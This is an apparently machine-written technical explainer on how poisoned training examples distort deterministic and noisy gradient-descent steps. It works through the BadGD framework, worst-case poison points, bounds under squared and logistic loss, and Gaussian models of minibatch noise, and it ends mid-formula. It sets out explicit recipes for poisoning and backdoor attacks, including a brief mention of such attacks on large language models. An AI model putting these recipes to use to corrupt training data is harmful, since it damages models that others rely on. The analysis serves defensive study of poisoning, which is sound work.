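# How poisoned data distorts the deterministic and noisy steps of stochastic gradient descent

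## What is a gradient step, and where does a poisoner get in?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training examples. Most modern models learn by gradient descent. A computer measures the model's error on a set of examples, works out which small change to the model would reduce that error, makes the change and repeats the process. An attacker who adds false examples to the set, or tampers with existing ones, alters those changes without touching the model or the computer. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known attack of this kind dates from 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The opportunities have grown since then because developers now train on large public datasets, and an attacker with little money could control a fraction of one.

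### Weights, loss and gradient

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) shows a cartoon network for telling dogs from humans in pictures. The link from "paw" to "dog" has a weight of 18 and the link from "paw" to "human" has a weight of 0.2, so signs of a paw count heavily towards "dog". Real networks can have billions of weights. The letter w stands for the whole list of them (a vector).

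A training example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is the answer that the model should give, called the label. The loss on one example, written ℓ(w; (x, y)), measures how far the model's answer is from y. For a model with a single weight that predicts w·x, a common choice is the squared loss, (y − wx)². The average loss over a dataset D of n examples is

L(w, D) = (1/n) × [ℓ(w; (x₁, y₁)) + … + ℓ(w; (xₙ, yₙ))].

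Statisticians call the loss on the training data the empirical risk. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes it as a surface where each point is a choice of weights and the height is the loss. Training is a search for a low point on this surface. The gradient, ∇L(w, D), lists the slopes at the current point, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so the learner (whoever trains the model) moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate γ sets how far they move.

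A model that predicts wx starts at w = 1 and trains on one example with x = 2 and y = 6. It predicts 2, so the squared loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −2(y − wx)x = −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. With a step size of γ = 0.1, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. With γ = 0.5, w rises to 9 and the loss rises to 144. The gradient gives the slope only at the current weight, so a long enough step overshoots the minimum.

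### Three update rules

The simplest rule uses every example at every step:

w′ = w − γ∇L(w, D).

In this deterministic step, the same weights and data always give the same result. Each step takes a lot of computation because it requires a pass over the whole dataset. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) uses a dataset of 60,000 examples, where the deterministic rule makes a single update per full pass.

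At the other extreme the learner could update after every single example. Those steps are cheap but erratic, because one example's gradient shows how to reduce the error on that example and may increase it on the others. The usual compromise is the minibatch step, which averages over a small random sample S of B examples:

w′ = w − γ × (1/B) × [sum of ∇ℓ(w; (xᵢ, yᵢ)) over the examples in S].

With batches of 100, the 60,000 examples give 600 updates per pass instead of one. Each step depends on which examples are drawn, but if every example is equally likely to be drawn, the average step over all possible draws equals the deterministic step. This method is usually called stochastic gradient descent, although some authors reserve the name for batches of one.

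The third rule adds randomness on purpose:

w′ = w − γ(∇L(w, D) + η), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here η is a random vector, drawn anew at each step, whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The change in the weights is therefore also Gaussian, with the deterministic step, −γ∇L(w, D), as its mean and a standard deviation of γσ in every coordinate. Learners add such noise mainly for privacy, to obscure the effect of any one person's data on the model. The standard method, DP-SGD, works on minibatches and shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length C before adding noise, as *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes. The noisy step above omits both the shortening and the minibatch sampling, which makes it easier to analyse.

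In all three rules, the data affect the update only through the gradient. The learner chooses γ, B and σ, and the learner's computer draws the samples and the noise, so a poisoner can influence the update only by changing the gradient. *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) defines poisoning as an arbitrary vector of bounded length added to the clean random gradient that the learner would otherwise receive at each step. Under this definition, flipped labels and doctored images are both ways of producing the extra vector.

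### Adding examples and altering them

In poisoning by addition, an attacker adds k examples to a clean dataset D₀ of n examples. The learner trains on all n + k examples without knowing which are poisoned, and the poison fraction is ρ = k/(n + k). Fake reviews and fake accounts are examples of this kind of poisoning. The clean examples remain in the dataset, so they still pull the average towards the value it would have without the poison.

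Poisoning by alteration changes k of the n examples without changing the size of the dataset, so ρ = k/n. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, the attacker either adds a small perturbation to each input and keeps its label, or keeps the inputs and flips each label with some probability. Altering an example replaces its clean contribution to the average gradient with a false one. When ρ is small, this barely reduces the number of clean examples, but losing a clean example can matter a good deal if its gradient was large.

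Attackers do not always control the labels. In NIST's example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software assigns the label. The attacker then has to poison the model through the inputs alone, which is called clean-label poisoning.

### What the attacker knows

Results about poisoning depend heavily on what the attacker knows. NIST sorts attacks into white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training settings; black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing; and gray-box, which falls in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they establish the worst case, and a defence that withstands it also withstands attackers who know less.

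The attacker in Wang, Mianjy and Arora's paper sees all the clean data and has unlimited computing power, but cannot predict the learner's random draws. A milder assumption is common in work on large language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and so can try out the attack in advance.

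An attacker needs less of this knowledge than earlier theory suggested, at least for simple models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider an attacker who has seen none of the training examples. For a linear classifier, the attacker knows only a bound on the size of the inputs, the number of examples, the training method with its settings, and the range of the model's outputs. They prove that adding one point is enough, with high probability, to plant a behaviour that the attacker can later switch on. Because the attacker knows so little, the guarantee requires a poison input whose length grows with the size of the dataset, and the proof does not address whether a filter would catch it.

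### False data and false gradients

In federated learning, an attacker can submit a gradient directly instead of poisoning the data. Many phones or other machines ("workers") compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server. If the server takes a plain average, an attacker who controls one worker and knows what the others are sending can set the average to any value. The attacker multiplies the desired average by the number of workers, subtracts the sum of the other workers' gradients, and submits the result. Computer scientists call workers that may send anything "Byzantine".

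A data poisoner has less freedom than an attacker who can submit false gradients, because an actual example has to produce the gradient. In linear regression with unlimited inputs, the poisoner can still produce any gradient g at a fixed w by setting x = g and choosing y so that −2(y − w·x) equals 1. Neural networks are more restrictive. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a 32 by 32 colour image gives an attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the weights of a typical network, so most gradients are out of reach. Their poison was weaker overall than false gradients, but it still reduced an image classifier to guessing, in some settings with only 1% of the data poisoned. However, their attacker knew the current weights and crafted new poison at every step, whereas most poisoners prepare their examples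 only once.

Data poisoning and false-gradient attacks are equivalent in one theoretical setting but differ in another. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that any false-gradient attack that settles down over time can be matched by a data-poisoning attack with the same end result. The proof assumes convex losses (bowl-shaped surfaces without separate valleys) and a personalised system in which each user, given enough honest data, recovers the model they prefer. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, studied how sensitive the trained model becomes to a change in one honest example, which governs how well it does on new data. With f of n workers corrupt, poisoned data add a term of order f/(n − f). Byzantine workers, which can send false gradients,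 can add one of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when they make up at least a third of the total. As the corrupt share nears one half, the first expression stays close to 1 and the second grows without limit. The difference arises because a poisoner fixes the dataset before training begins, while a Byzantine worker can observe training and adapt its gradients.

Poisoned data are still the more widespread danger. They work even when a trusted party computes every gradient correctly, and nothing about the computation looks wrong afterwards. From here on, this report considers an attacker who tampers only with data.

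### Three things to distort

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) described poison by its gradient, comparing clean and poison gradients by length and direction. Wang and Cheng (2024) later introduced the framework that now shapes this subject in *BadGD*, which separates three quantities that an added point can distort. They were motivated partly by privacy auditing, in which testers plant an example, known as a canary, to find out how much a supposedly private training method leaks. Testers had chosen their canaries ad hoc, and Wang and Cheng wanted a systematic method.

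| Target | What kind of thing it is | How BadGD measures the distortion | BadGD's name for the worst point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A number, L(w, D) | Change in the average loss | Max RiskWarp Trigger |
| Deterministic step | A vector, −γ∇L(w, D) | Length of the change in the gradient | Max GradWarp Trigger |
| Noisy step | A distribution, N(−γ∇L(w, D), γ²σ²I) | How well an observer could tell the clean and poisoned distributions apart | Max GradDistWarp Trigger |

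Separating these measures is useful because a point can have a large effect by one measure and little or none by another. Under the squared loss with one weight, an added point with x = 0 and y = 100 has a loss of 10,000 whatever the weight is, so its gradient is zero. The point inflates the reported loss but does not itself push the weight. Noise may also hide a push that would be obvious in a deterministic step if σ is large.

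Wang and Cheng call the third target the "stochastic gradient", a term that usually means the minibatch gradient. Their rule uses the full dataset, and all its randomness comes from added noise, so minibatches need a separate argument. In their formulas, the added point moves the centre of the distribution but doesn't change its spread, although they write that attackers can exploit this target to inject noise and uncertainty into training.

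The other term is "backdoor trigger", which usually means a pattern that the attacker puts into some training examples, such as a sticker on pictures of stop signs, and later shows the model to set off the wrong answer. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. BadGD's trigger, more plainly called a "poison point", is one added training example, v = (x_v, y_v), so that D₁ = D₀ ∪ {v}, and nobody has to show the model anything afterwards.

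A more serious limit is that BadGD picks each poison point, v*(w), to do the most damage at one fixed set of weights w. The recipes use w directly, and those for the two kinds of step also use the average of y·x over the clean data, which puts the attacker near the white-box end. But the poison stays fixed in the dataset while the weights change after every step. In the one-weight model, a poison point with x = 2 and y = 10 has a gradient of −40 at w = 0. At w = 5 the model predicts its label exactly, so the gradient is zero. The most damaging point at the start of training may therefore be harmless halfway through, so BadGD's results apply to a single step, and a whole training run needs separate analysis.

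### A running example

A small example lets us check the formulas by hand. The model has one weight, w, and predicts w·x. Training has reached w = 1. The clean dataset has 99 points, each with x = +1 or x = −1 and y = x, so the model already predicts every clean label exactly. The loss is the squared loss, (y − wx)², and the learning rate is γ = 0.1.

The attacker adds one point, with x = −1 and y = +1. The dataset now has 100 examples, so ρ is 1/100. The new point's input is the same size as the others and its label also appears in the clean data, but the two are wrongly paired.

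## How far can poisoned examples move the deterministic step?

A deterministic step follows the average gradient over the whole dataset, and the average over a poisoned dataset splits into a clean part and a poisoned part. Let g_clean be the average gradient of the n clean examples at the current weights, and let g_poison be the average gradient of the k poison points at the same weights. The n + k gradients add up to n·g_clean + k·g_poison. Dividing by n + k, with ρ = k/(n + k), gives

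∇L(w, D₁) = (1 − ρ) g_clean + ρ g_poison.

Subtracting g_clean leaves the gradient shift:

gradient shift = ρ (g_poison − g_clean).

The learner multiplies the gradient by −γ, so the weights end up −γρ(g_poison − g_clean) away from where a clean step would have taken them. This is exact for any loss that has a gradient. Wang and Cheng prove three lemmas, all correct, for one added point, where ρ = 1/(n + 1). Lemmas 1 and 3 establish this identity, and Lemma 2 shows that the added point changes the average loss by 1/(n + 1) times the difference between its loss and the clean average.

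If the attacker alters k of the n examples instead of adding new ones, the shift is ρ(g_poison − g_old), where ρ = k/n and g_old is the average gradient of those k examples before the change. An attacker who can choose which examples to alter can therefore cause a larger shift by picking ones whose original gradients were large and pointed opposite to g_poison.

### Dilution, and why it offers no guarantee

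One poisoned example in a million contributes about a millionth of the weight in the average gradient. If a fraction ρ of the data is poisoned, cancelling the clean gradient completely requires ρ g_poison = −(1 − ρ) g_clean. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average poison gradient must be 99 times as long as the average clean gradient and point the opposite way. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* describes a long gradient opposed to the clean one as the expected sign of an attack on a model's overall accuracy. Bouaziz and colleagues used the same idea in one of their attacks. They calculated a false gradient that would reverse the average, so that the learner would increase the loss instead of reducing it, and then searched for images whose gradients were as close to it as possible.

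The factor of 99 is relative to the clean gradient, which shrinks as training approaches a minimum. In the running example, the model already fits every clean point, so the clean gradient is zero and any nonzero poison gradient determines the step's direction.

Dilution divides the poison gradient by a fixed number but does not limit its size. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the false-gradient attack on a plain average works just as well when the contributions have unequal non-zero weights. Hoang (2024) extends the argument to data in *The poison of dimensionality*. Under the squared loss, one added example can make any chosen model parameters minimize the average loss if its gradient at those parameters cancels the sum of the clean gradients.

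Suppose the attacker in the running example wants the model to end up at w = −1. At that weight, each of the 99 clean points has a gradient of −4, for a total of −396. A poisoned point with x = 1 and y = −199 has a gradient of +396 there, which cancels that total and makes w = −1 the exact minimum. The point's input is ordinary, but its label is so extreme that a simple check on the range of labels would reject it.

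A long input can enlarge the gradient just as an extreme label can. Under the squared loss, the input enters the gradient twice, once through the error and once as a multiplier, so the gradient grows with the square of the input's length. The length therefore only has to grow like √n to keep up with a growing dataset. The hinge loss is zero for points classified correctly by a sufficient margin and rises linearly otherwise. Its gradient is only proportional to the input, so the single poison point of Peinemann and colleagues has to lengthen in proportion to n. Their proof measures every gradient along the poison's direction. If each clean input has length at most R and the cosine of its angle with that direction is at most τ, then n clean examples can oppose the poison by at most nτR, and the poison's length has to exceed that. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly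 perpendicular to most data, which keeps τ small. On real datasets, including the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded every time with poison far shorter than the worst-case formula requires.

### The largest gradient under the squared loss

Most learners can enforce some limits on their data. Let R be the greatest length an input may have and let labels lie between −B and B. The squared-loss gradient is −2(y − w·x)x, and its length is 2|y − w·x|‖x‖. The prediction w·x cannot exceed R‖w‖ in size, so the error cannot exceed B + R‖w‖, and

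‖∇ℓ‖ ≤ 2R(B + R‖w‖).

A point reaches this limit when its input has length R and points opposite to w while its label is +B. The model then predicts −R‖w‖, which is as far below the label as the bounds permit. An input of length R along w with label −B gives the same gradient. In both cases the gradient points along w, so the step moves the weights towards zero. If w is zero, the direction of the input doesn't matter and the limit is 2RB.

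When the clean gradient is zero, the longest poison gradient also gives the largest shift. Otherwise the shift is at most ρ[2R(B + R‖w‖) + ‖g_clean‖], and the best input may tilt away from the line of w to oppose the clean gradient. The best label is still always at one end of its range. For a fixed non-zero input, the squared length of g_poison − g_clean is a quadratic in y with a positive leading coefficient, 4‖x‖², so its maximum on an interval is at one of the ends.

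In the running example R, B and w all equal 1, so the limit is 4. The attacker's point, with x = −1 and y = +1, reaches this limit, so no other single point within these bounds moves the weight further. The model predicts −1, the error is 2 and the gradient is −2 × 2 × (−1) = 4. The clean gradient is zero, so the gradient shift is 4/100 = 0.04 and the weight moves from 1 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.996. Even if every point in the dataset were like this one, the weight would only move to 0.6 in one step.

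An attacker can push the weight up much less strongly than down. If t is the prediction w·x, the component of the gradient that lengthens or shortens w is w·∇ℓ = 2t(t − y), which never falls below −B²/2. A longer input strengthens the upward push, but it also raises the prediction towards the label, which reduces the error. In the running example, the strongest upward push comes from x = 0.5 and y = 1, where the gradient is −0.5, an eighth the size of the strongest downward one.

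The table shows one step from w = 1 for each of five possible additions to the 99 clean points. The last addition violates the bound on inputs.

| Added point (x, y) | Its loss | Its gradient | Change in average loss | Gradient shift | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1), the attacker's point | 4 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.996 |
| (0.5, +1) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.0025 | −0.005 | 1.0005 |
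| (0, +1) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, +1), a copy of a clean point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−100, +1) | 10,201 | 20,200 | 102.01 | 202 | −19.2 |

### Testing the Max RiskWarp and Max GradWarp points

Wang and Cheng also work with the squared loss. In Lemmas 5 and 7, they correctly rewrite the problems of distorting the loss and distorting the deterministic step in terms of averages over the clean data. The errors are in Lemmas 6 and 8, where they turn the rewritten problems into recipes.

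The Max RiskWarp Trigger has input −αw and label B, where α is any positive constant. Its loss is (B + α‖w‖²)². The input's direction and the label are correct, but the loss grows without limit as α grows, so it has no maximum unless the input is bounded. Setting α = R/‖w‖ fixes this and gives the worst point from the previous section, which in the running example is the attacker's point (−1, +1). Lemma 6 also omits the dilution shown in Lemma 2, so it gives a distortion of 4 in this case, when the average loss changes by 0.04.

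The recipe for the Max GradWarp Trigger fails more seriously. It sets the input to αw and the label to ⟨w, S_yx⟩/(α‖w‖²), where S_yx is the average of y·x over the clean data. In the running example S_yx is 1, so α = 1 gives the point x = 1, y = 1. The model fits this point perfectly, so its gradient is zero. The clean gradient is also zero, so the point that is supposed to be the most damaging causes no distortion. The formula in Lemma 8 gives the same result, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Other values of α do not help, because the input α and the label 1/α must both lie between −1 and 1. This leaves only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are both copies of clean points.

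Wang and Cheng's mistake is in how they choose the label. After fixing the input, they write the part of the expression that contains the label, ‖S_yx − y_v αw‖², as a quadratic in y_v with leading coefficient α²‖w‖². They then complete the square and choose the label that makes the squared bracket zero. Because the leading coefficient is positive, this label minimises the term they meant to maximise. They also treat this term separately from the rest of the expression, although the two are vectors that can reinforce or cancel each other.

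Just after Lemma 8, they write that the result "does not match our design principle" and suggest that a different norm might change it. The one-weight model rules this out, because with a single weight every norm is a multiple of the absolute value, so zero remains zero. The correction is to move the label to whichever end of its range is further from the bottom of the full parabola. When the clean gradient is zero and the input has its full length R along the line of w, this gives the same point as the repaired Max RiskWarp recipe.

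The original recipe does produce a shift with long inputs. For α = 10, it gives x = 10 and y = 0.1, with a gradient of 198. An input of the same length with a label at its limit, (−10, +1), has a gradient of 220, so nearly all of the effect comes from the input's length. Lemma 8 gives the distortion as 99, but the true gradient shift is 1.98. The formula omits a factor of 2/(n + 1), where the 2 comes from differentiating the square and the 1/(n + 1) comes from averaging over all n + 1 examples.

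### Logistic loss

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss instead, which limits the poisoner more. With labels of +1 and −1, this loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), and its gradient is −s·y·x, where s is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. Since s cannot exceed 1, the gradient is never longer than the input, however wrong the model is. The shift is therefore at most 2ρR, regardless of w.

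With the logistic loss, the clean points in the running example no longer have zero gradient at w = 1. Each has a gradient of −0.269, because more confidence in a correct answer always reduces the logistic loss a little. The poison point has a gradient of 0.731, so the gradient shift is (0.731 + 0.269)/100 = 0.01, a quarter of its earlier value. A clean step would have taken the weight to 1.0269, and the poisoned step takes it to 1.0259, so the poison slightly slows the weight's growth but does not reverse it.

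The logistic loss also rules out some directions. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) use the mixture identity to study which weights an attacker can make stationary, meaning that the mixed gradient there is zero. For the squared loss with unbounded data, any positive poison fraction is enough. For the logistic loss, they show that w·∇ℓ never falls below about −0.28, even with unbounded inputs, so a poison point can lengthen the weights only slightly. Some targets are therefore out of reach until the ratio of poison to clean examples, k/n, is at least w·g_clean/0.28, where g_clean is the clean gradient at the target. In the running example, w·∇ℓ is −0.269 for the clean points, which is already close to the lower bound.

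This contradicts Hoang's claim that one example can also produce any gradient under the logistic loss. Using labels of 0 and 1, Hoang divides the desired gradient g by σ(w·g), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns scores into probabilities, and uses the result as the input with label 0. But changing the input also changes the probability, so the two factors do not cancel. For w = 1 and a desired gradient of −1, the formula gives an input of about −3.7, where the actual gradient is about −0.09. Hoang's result for the squared loss still holds. Hoang also points out that bounding the inputs blocks this kind of single-point attack.

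### Deep networks

In a deep network, bounding the data no longer bounds the gradient for all weights. The simplest example is a model that predicts a·b·x, with weights a and b, and trains on the logistic loss. Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. With a = b = 1, the poison point (−1, +1) has a gradient of length 1.03. With a = 100 and b = 0.01, the model makes the same predictions, but the same point has a gradient of length 73.

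Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, derived the general version while looking for a way to pick informative training examples with little computation. For each layer, their upper bound on one example's gradient is the product of the length of the layer's input, the slope of the loss at the network's output, and a factor that contains the weights of every later layer. The bound therefore changes as training changes those weights. One remedy is to constrain the layers. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) proves that a single number then bounds the gradient for all inputs, labels and permitted weights. However, if the layers may stretch their inputs by a factor much larger than one, that number becomes too large to be useful. Clipping each example's gradient, as DP-SGD does, avoids this problem without constraining the layers.

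A learner can also compute limits for a particular network and dataset. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks ranges of possible values through the network, the gradient calculation and each update to find a region containing every set of weights an attacker could have produced. It treats attackers who can only perturb existing examples by a limited amount separately from those who can insert arbitrary ones. The region may also include many sets of weights the attacker could not have produced, so it gives an upper limit on the attacker's power rather than an estimate of it.

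### Large losses, large gradients and lasting damage

For a linear model under the squared loss, the length of an example's gradient is 2‖x‖√ℓ. Among inputs of equal length, a larger loss means a longer gradient, and when both bounds apply, the same point maximises both the loss and the gradient length. When input lengths differ, a larger loss need not mean a longer gradient, as the zero-input point in the table shows.

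In neural networks, the link between an example's loss and the length of its gradient can fail in more ways. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) reports both quantities for the first 20,000 examples seen in training, on several tasks. They were correlated, and examples with long gradients also had large losses. But in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, some examples had a high loss and a very short gradient. The network there used tanh, an activation function that flattens out at both ends. A unit stuck at the wrong end gives a badly wrong output, and a small change in its weights barely alters that output, so the gradient almost vanishes. An attacker who searches for points that the model gets badly wrong may therefore find many that have almost no effect on the next step.

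Attacks on regression models tend to use points like the worst case derived above. StatP, an attack from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), draws points from a Gaussian fitted to the training data, rounds their features to the corners of the permitted range and sets each label to whichever limit gives the larger loss. The attacker must be able to query the model but doesn't need to know its weights. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested StatP on 26 datasets and found it ineffective against nonlinear models. A flexible curve can bend to fit the corner points and leave its predictions elsewhere almost unchanged, whereas a straight line cannot pass through both the corners and the clean data. A large shift in one step is therefore weak evidence that the finished model is damaged.

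Extreme points are also easy to filter out. The gradient shift is the product of the poison fraction ρ and the gradient difference, so when ρ is small, an attacker can get roughly the same effect from ten times as many points, each with a tenth of the difference. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that real attackers will often prefer to use more points that are each less extreme. A defender who detects poison may throw away the whole dataset, and when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw, compromising more of them takes little extra effort.

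The best point to add can be quite different when the attacker wants to raise the loss after retraining. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, study database indexes that use a fitted line to predict a record's position from its key. The attacker may insert one new key between the smallest and largest existing ones. They prove that if any insertion raises the error of the refitted line, the most damaging one is right next to an existing key. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the most damaging insertion is 12. A new key also moves every later record up by one position, which changes the labels of clean examples. The mixture identity for added points assumes that clean examples stay unchanged, so it does not cover this attack.

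## Why is the random step modelled as a Gaussian around the deterministic one?

Most learners take a random step, which theorists usually model as a Gaussian whose mean is the deterministic step. Papers often conflate three reasons for this. First, a minibatch gradient is an average of random draws, and such averages tend to be roughly Gaussian. Second, some learners add Gaussian noise on purpose, which makes the model exact. Third, Gaussians are easy to calculate with, whatever the real noise looks like. It matters which reason a paper relies on, because a result that depends on added noise doesn't automatically hold for ordinary minibatch training.

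### The mean and covariance of a minibatch gradient

Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i at the current weights. If every example is equally likely to be drawn, each drawn gradient has mean ∇L, so the average of B of them does too.

The spread depends on how much the examples disagree. The covariance of a single draw is

Σ(w) = (1/n) × [sum of (gᵢ − ∇L)(gᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ over all n examples].

The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of the gradient for each weight, and the other entries show which weights' gradients rise and fall together. If the learner puts each example back before drawing the next, the draws are independent and their covariances add, so the sum of B draws has covariance BΣ. Dividing the sum by B divides its covariance by B², so the average has covariance Σ/B. Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the typical length of the noise.

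Learners usually draw without putting examples back. The n deviations from the mean add up to zero, so drawing one large gradient makes the next draw slightly smaller on average, and the covariance between any two draws is −Σ/(n − 1). Including these cross terms gives

covariance of the minibatch gradient = (Σ/B) × (n − B)/(n − 1).

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula. For 60,000 examples and batches of 100, the correction factor is 0.998, so most authors ignore it. When B = n, the factor is zero and the minibatch step becomes the deterministic step. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) point out in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the way the learner samples determines this covariance matrix, so theorists don't need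 to postulate one, as they often did in earlier work.

### Why the average is roughly Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws with finite variance is close to Gaussian, whatever the distribution of a single draw. The running example cannot illustrate this because all its clean points have the same gradient, −2(1 − w), so clean minibatches have no sampling noise. Suppose instead a dataset has 100 examples with x = 1, half labelled 0.5 and half labelled 2.5. At w = 2, the squared-loss gradients are 3 and −1, with mean 1 and variance 4.

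A batch of one example gives either 3 or −1, neither of which is near the mean of 1. A batch of 25, drawn with replacement, gives one of 26 possible averages spaced 0.16 apart. Their probabilities form a bell shape around 1 with a standard deviation of 2/√25 = 0.4. The learner moves the wrong way if the average is negative. The exact probability of this is 0.73%, and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.62%.

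The variance is always finite in a fixed dataset, so the practical condition is that B is large enough. B has to be larger if a few examples have very large gradients. When the learner samples without replacement, the number of examples left out of the batch must be large too. The theorem also assumes that the number of weights stays fixed while B grows, but a large network has far more weights than a batch has examples.

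Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, used the central limit theorem to write the minibatch gradient as the full gradient plus Gaussian noise. Citing earlier experiments, they reported that batches of a few hundred examples were enough to make this approximation accurate in a wide range of settings. That is a rule of thumb, and other researchers have since reported heavier-tailed noise in some networks.

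### From separate steps to a continuous path

If the minibatch noise is Gaussian, one step changes the weights by approximately

w′ − w ≈ −γ∇L(w) + γ × N(0, Σ/B).

Theorists often replace the sequence of steps with a continuous path. They measure training time t so that each step takes γ units, and obtain the stochastic differential equation

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(γ/B) Σ(w)^½ dW.

The first term is a steady pull downhill. In the second, W is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter whose variance grows in proportion to time. Over an interval of length γ, the jitter has variance γ, and scaling the jitter by the factor in front gives a variance of γ²Σ/B, the same as that of one minibatch step. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) justifies the equation on the grounds that simulating it in time steps of γ produces Gaussian minibatch steps. *Physics-Guided Policy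 Optimization with Self-Distillation* (2026) specifies that distributions and averages converge as the learning rate shrinks, which does not mean that the equation reproduces any particular training run.

The central limit theorem can also apply across steps. When γ is small, the weights barely move over hundreds of steps, so the noise from those steps adds up much as it would within one large batch. According to Corlouer and colleagues, this requires the accumulated variance to approach a continuous function of time and rare, very large jumps to contribute a vanishing share of it (the Lindeberg condition). *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a result of this type and illustrates it by estimating a median from 50,000 samples. The gradient for a median depends only on the sample's direction from the current estimate, not its distance, so no single-sample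 step is close to Gaussian. The rescaled fluctuations over the whole run still behave like a diffusion.

The weights can therefore have a Gaussian distribution after many steps even if no individual step does. An analysis of a single step, such as BadGD's, can't use this second argument, so it would need large batches to justify treating minibatch noise as Gaussian.

For the weights themselves, the equation is an approximation at small but positive learning rates. As Zantedeschi and Muthuraman explain, it is not exactly the limit of training as the learning rate γ goes to zero. A period of length t contains t/γ steps, and each adds a variance of about γ²Σ/B, so the total is about tγΣ/B. With a fixed batch size B, this total vanishes as γ shrinks, leaving a deterministic curve. The Gaussian limit appears only after magnifying the deviations from that curve by √(B/γ).

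### Mandt, Hoffman and Blei

The modern version of this picture owes much to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017), which extends their 2016 conference paper, *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*. Mathematicians had long used differential equations to study noisy algorithms, and the 2017 paper uses them to find where the weights end up if the learning rate stays constant. The weights approach a minimum and then keep moving around it. Mandt and colleagues wanted to use this movement to sample plausible weights with little computation.

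They made four assumptions:

1. The minibatch noise is Gaussian, with covariance Σ/B.
2. Σ is roughly constant in the region where the weights move.
3. The continuous equation approximates the separate steps well.
4. The loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl, with a curvature matrix A.

Together these give an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is Brownian motion with a pull towards a centre. In the long run the weights have a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, with a covariance V that satisfies

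AV + VA = (γ/B)Σ.

For a single weight with curvature a and gradient variance s², this gives V = γs²/(2aB). The dataset with labels 0.5 and 2.5 meets the second and fourth assumptions exactly, with a = 2 and s² = 4. For γ = 0.1 and B = 25, the formula gives a variance of 0.004 around the minimum at w = 1.5. Solving directly for the separate steps gives 0.0044, so the continuous approximation is about 10% too low.

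Mandt and colleagues tested the prediction on three real datasets. They fitted linear regressions to 4,898 wine ratings and 45,730 protein structures, with batches of 100, and a logistic regression to 245,057 examples from a skin-segmentation dataset, with batches of 10,000. The covariance of the weights agreed closely with the formula. The models were small, with 3 to 11 input features, and the researchers tested the combined long-run effect of the assumptions, not the shape of individual steps. They also warn that the assumptions often fail early in training, before the weights get near a minimum. Their results are good evidence for the Gaussian approximation near the minimum of a simple model, but provide little evidence about the first steps of a deep network.

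### Noise that the learner adds

From known weights, a single noisy step is distributed exactly as N(−γ∇L, γ²σ²I) for any dataset and any loss with a gradient, so none of these approximations is needed. After that step the weights are random, and the distribution after two steps is generally not Gaussian unless the gradient is a linear function of the weights.

DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced, adds its noise to the clipped gradients. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021) writes out the result, which in the present notation is

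(1/B) × [sum of the clipped gradients + N(0, z²C²I)].

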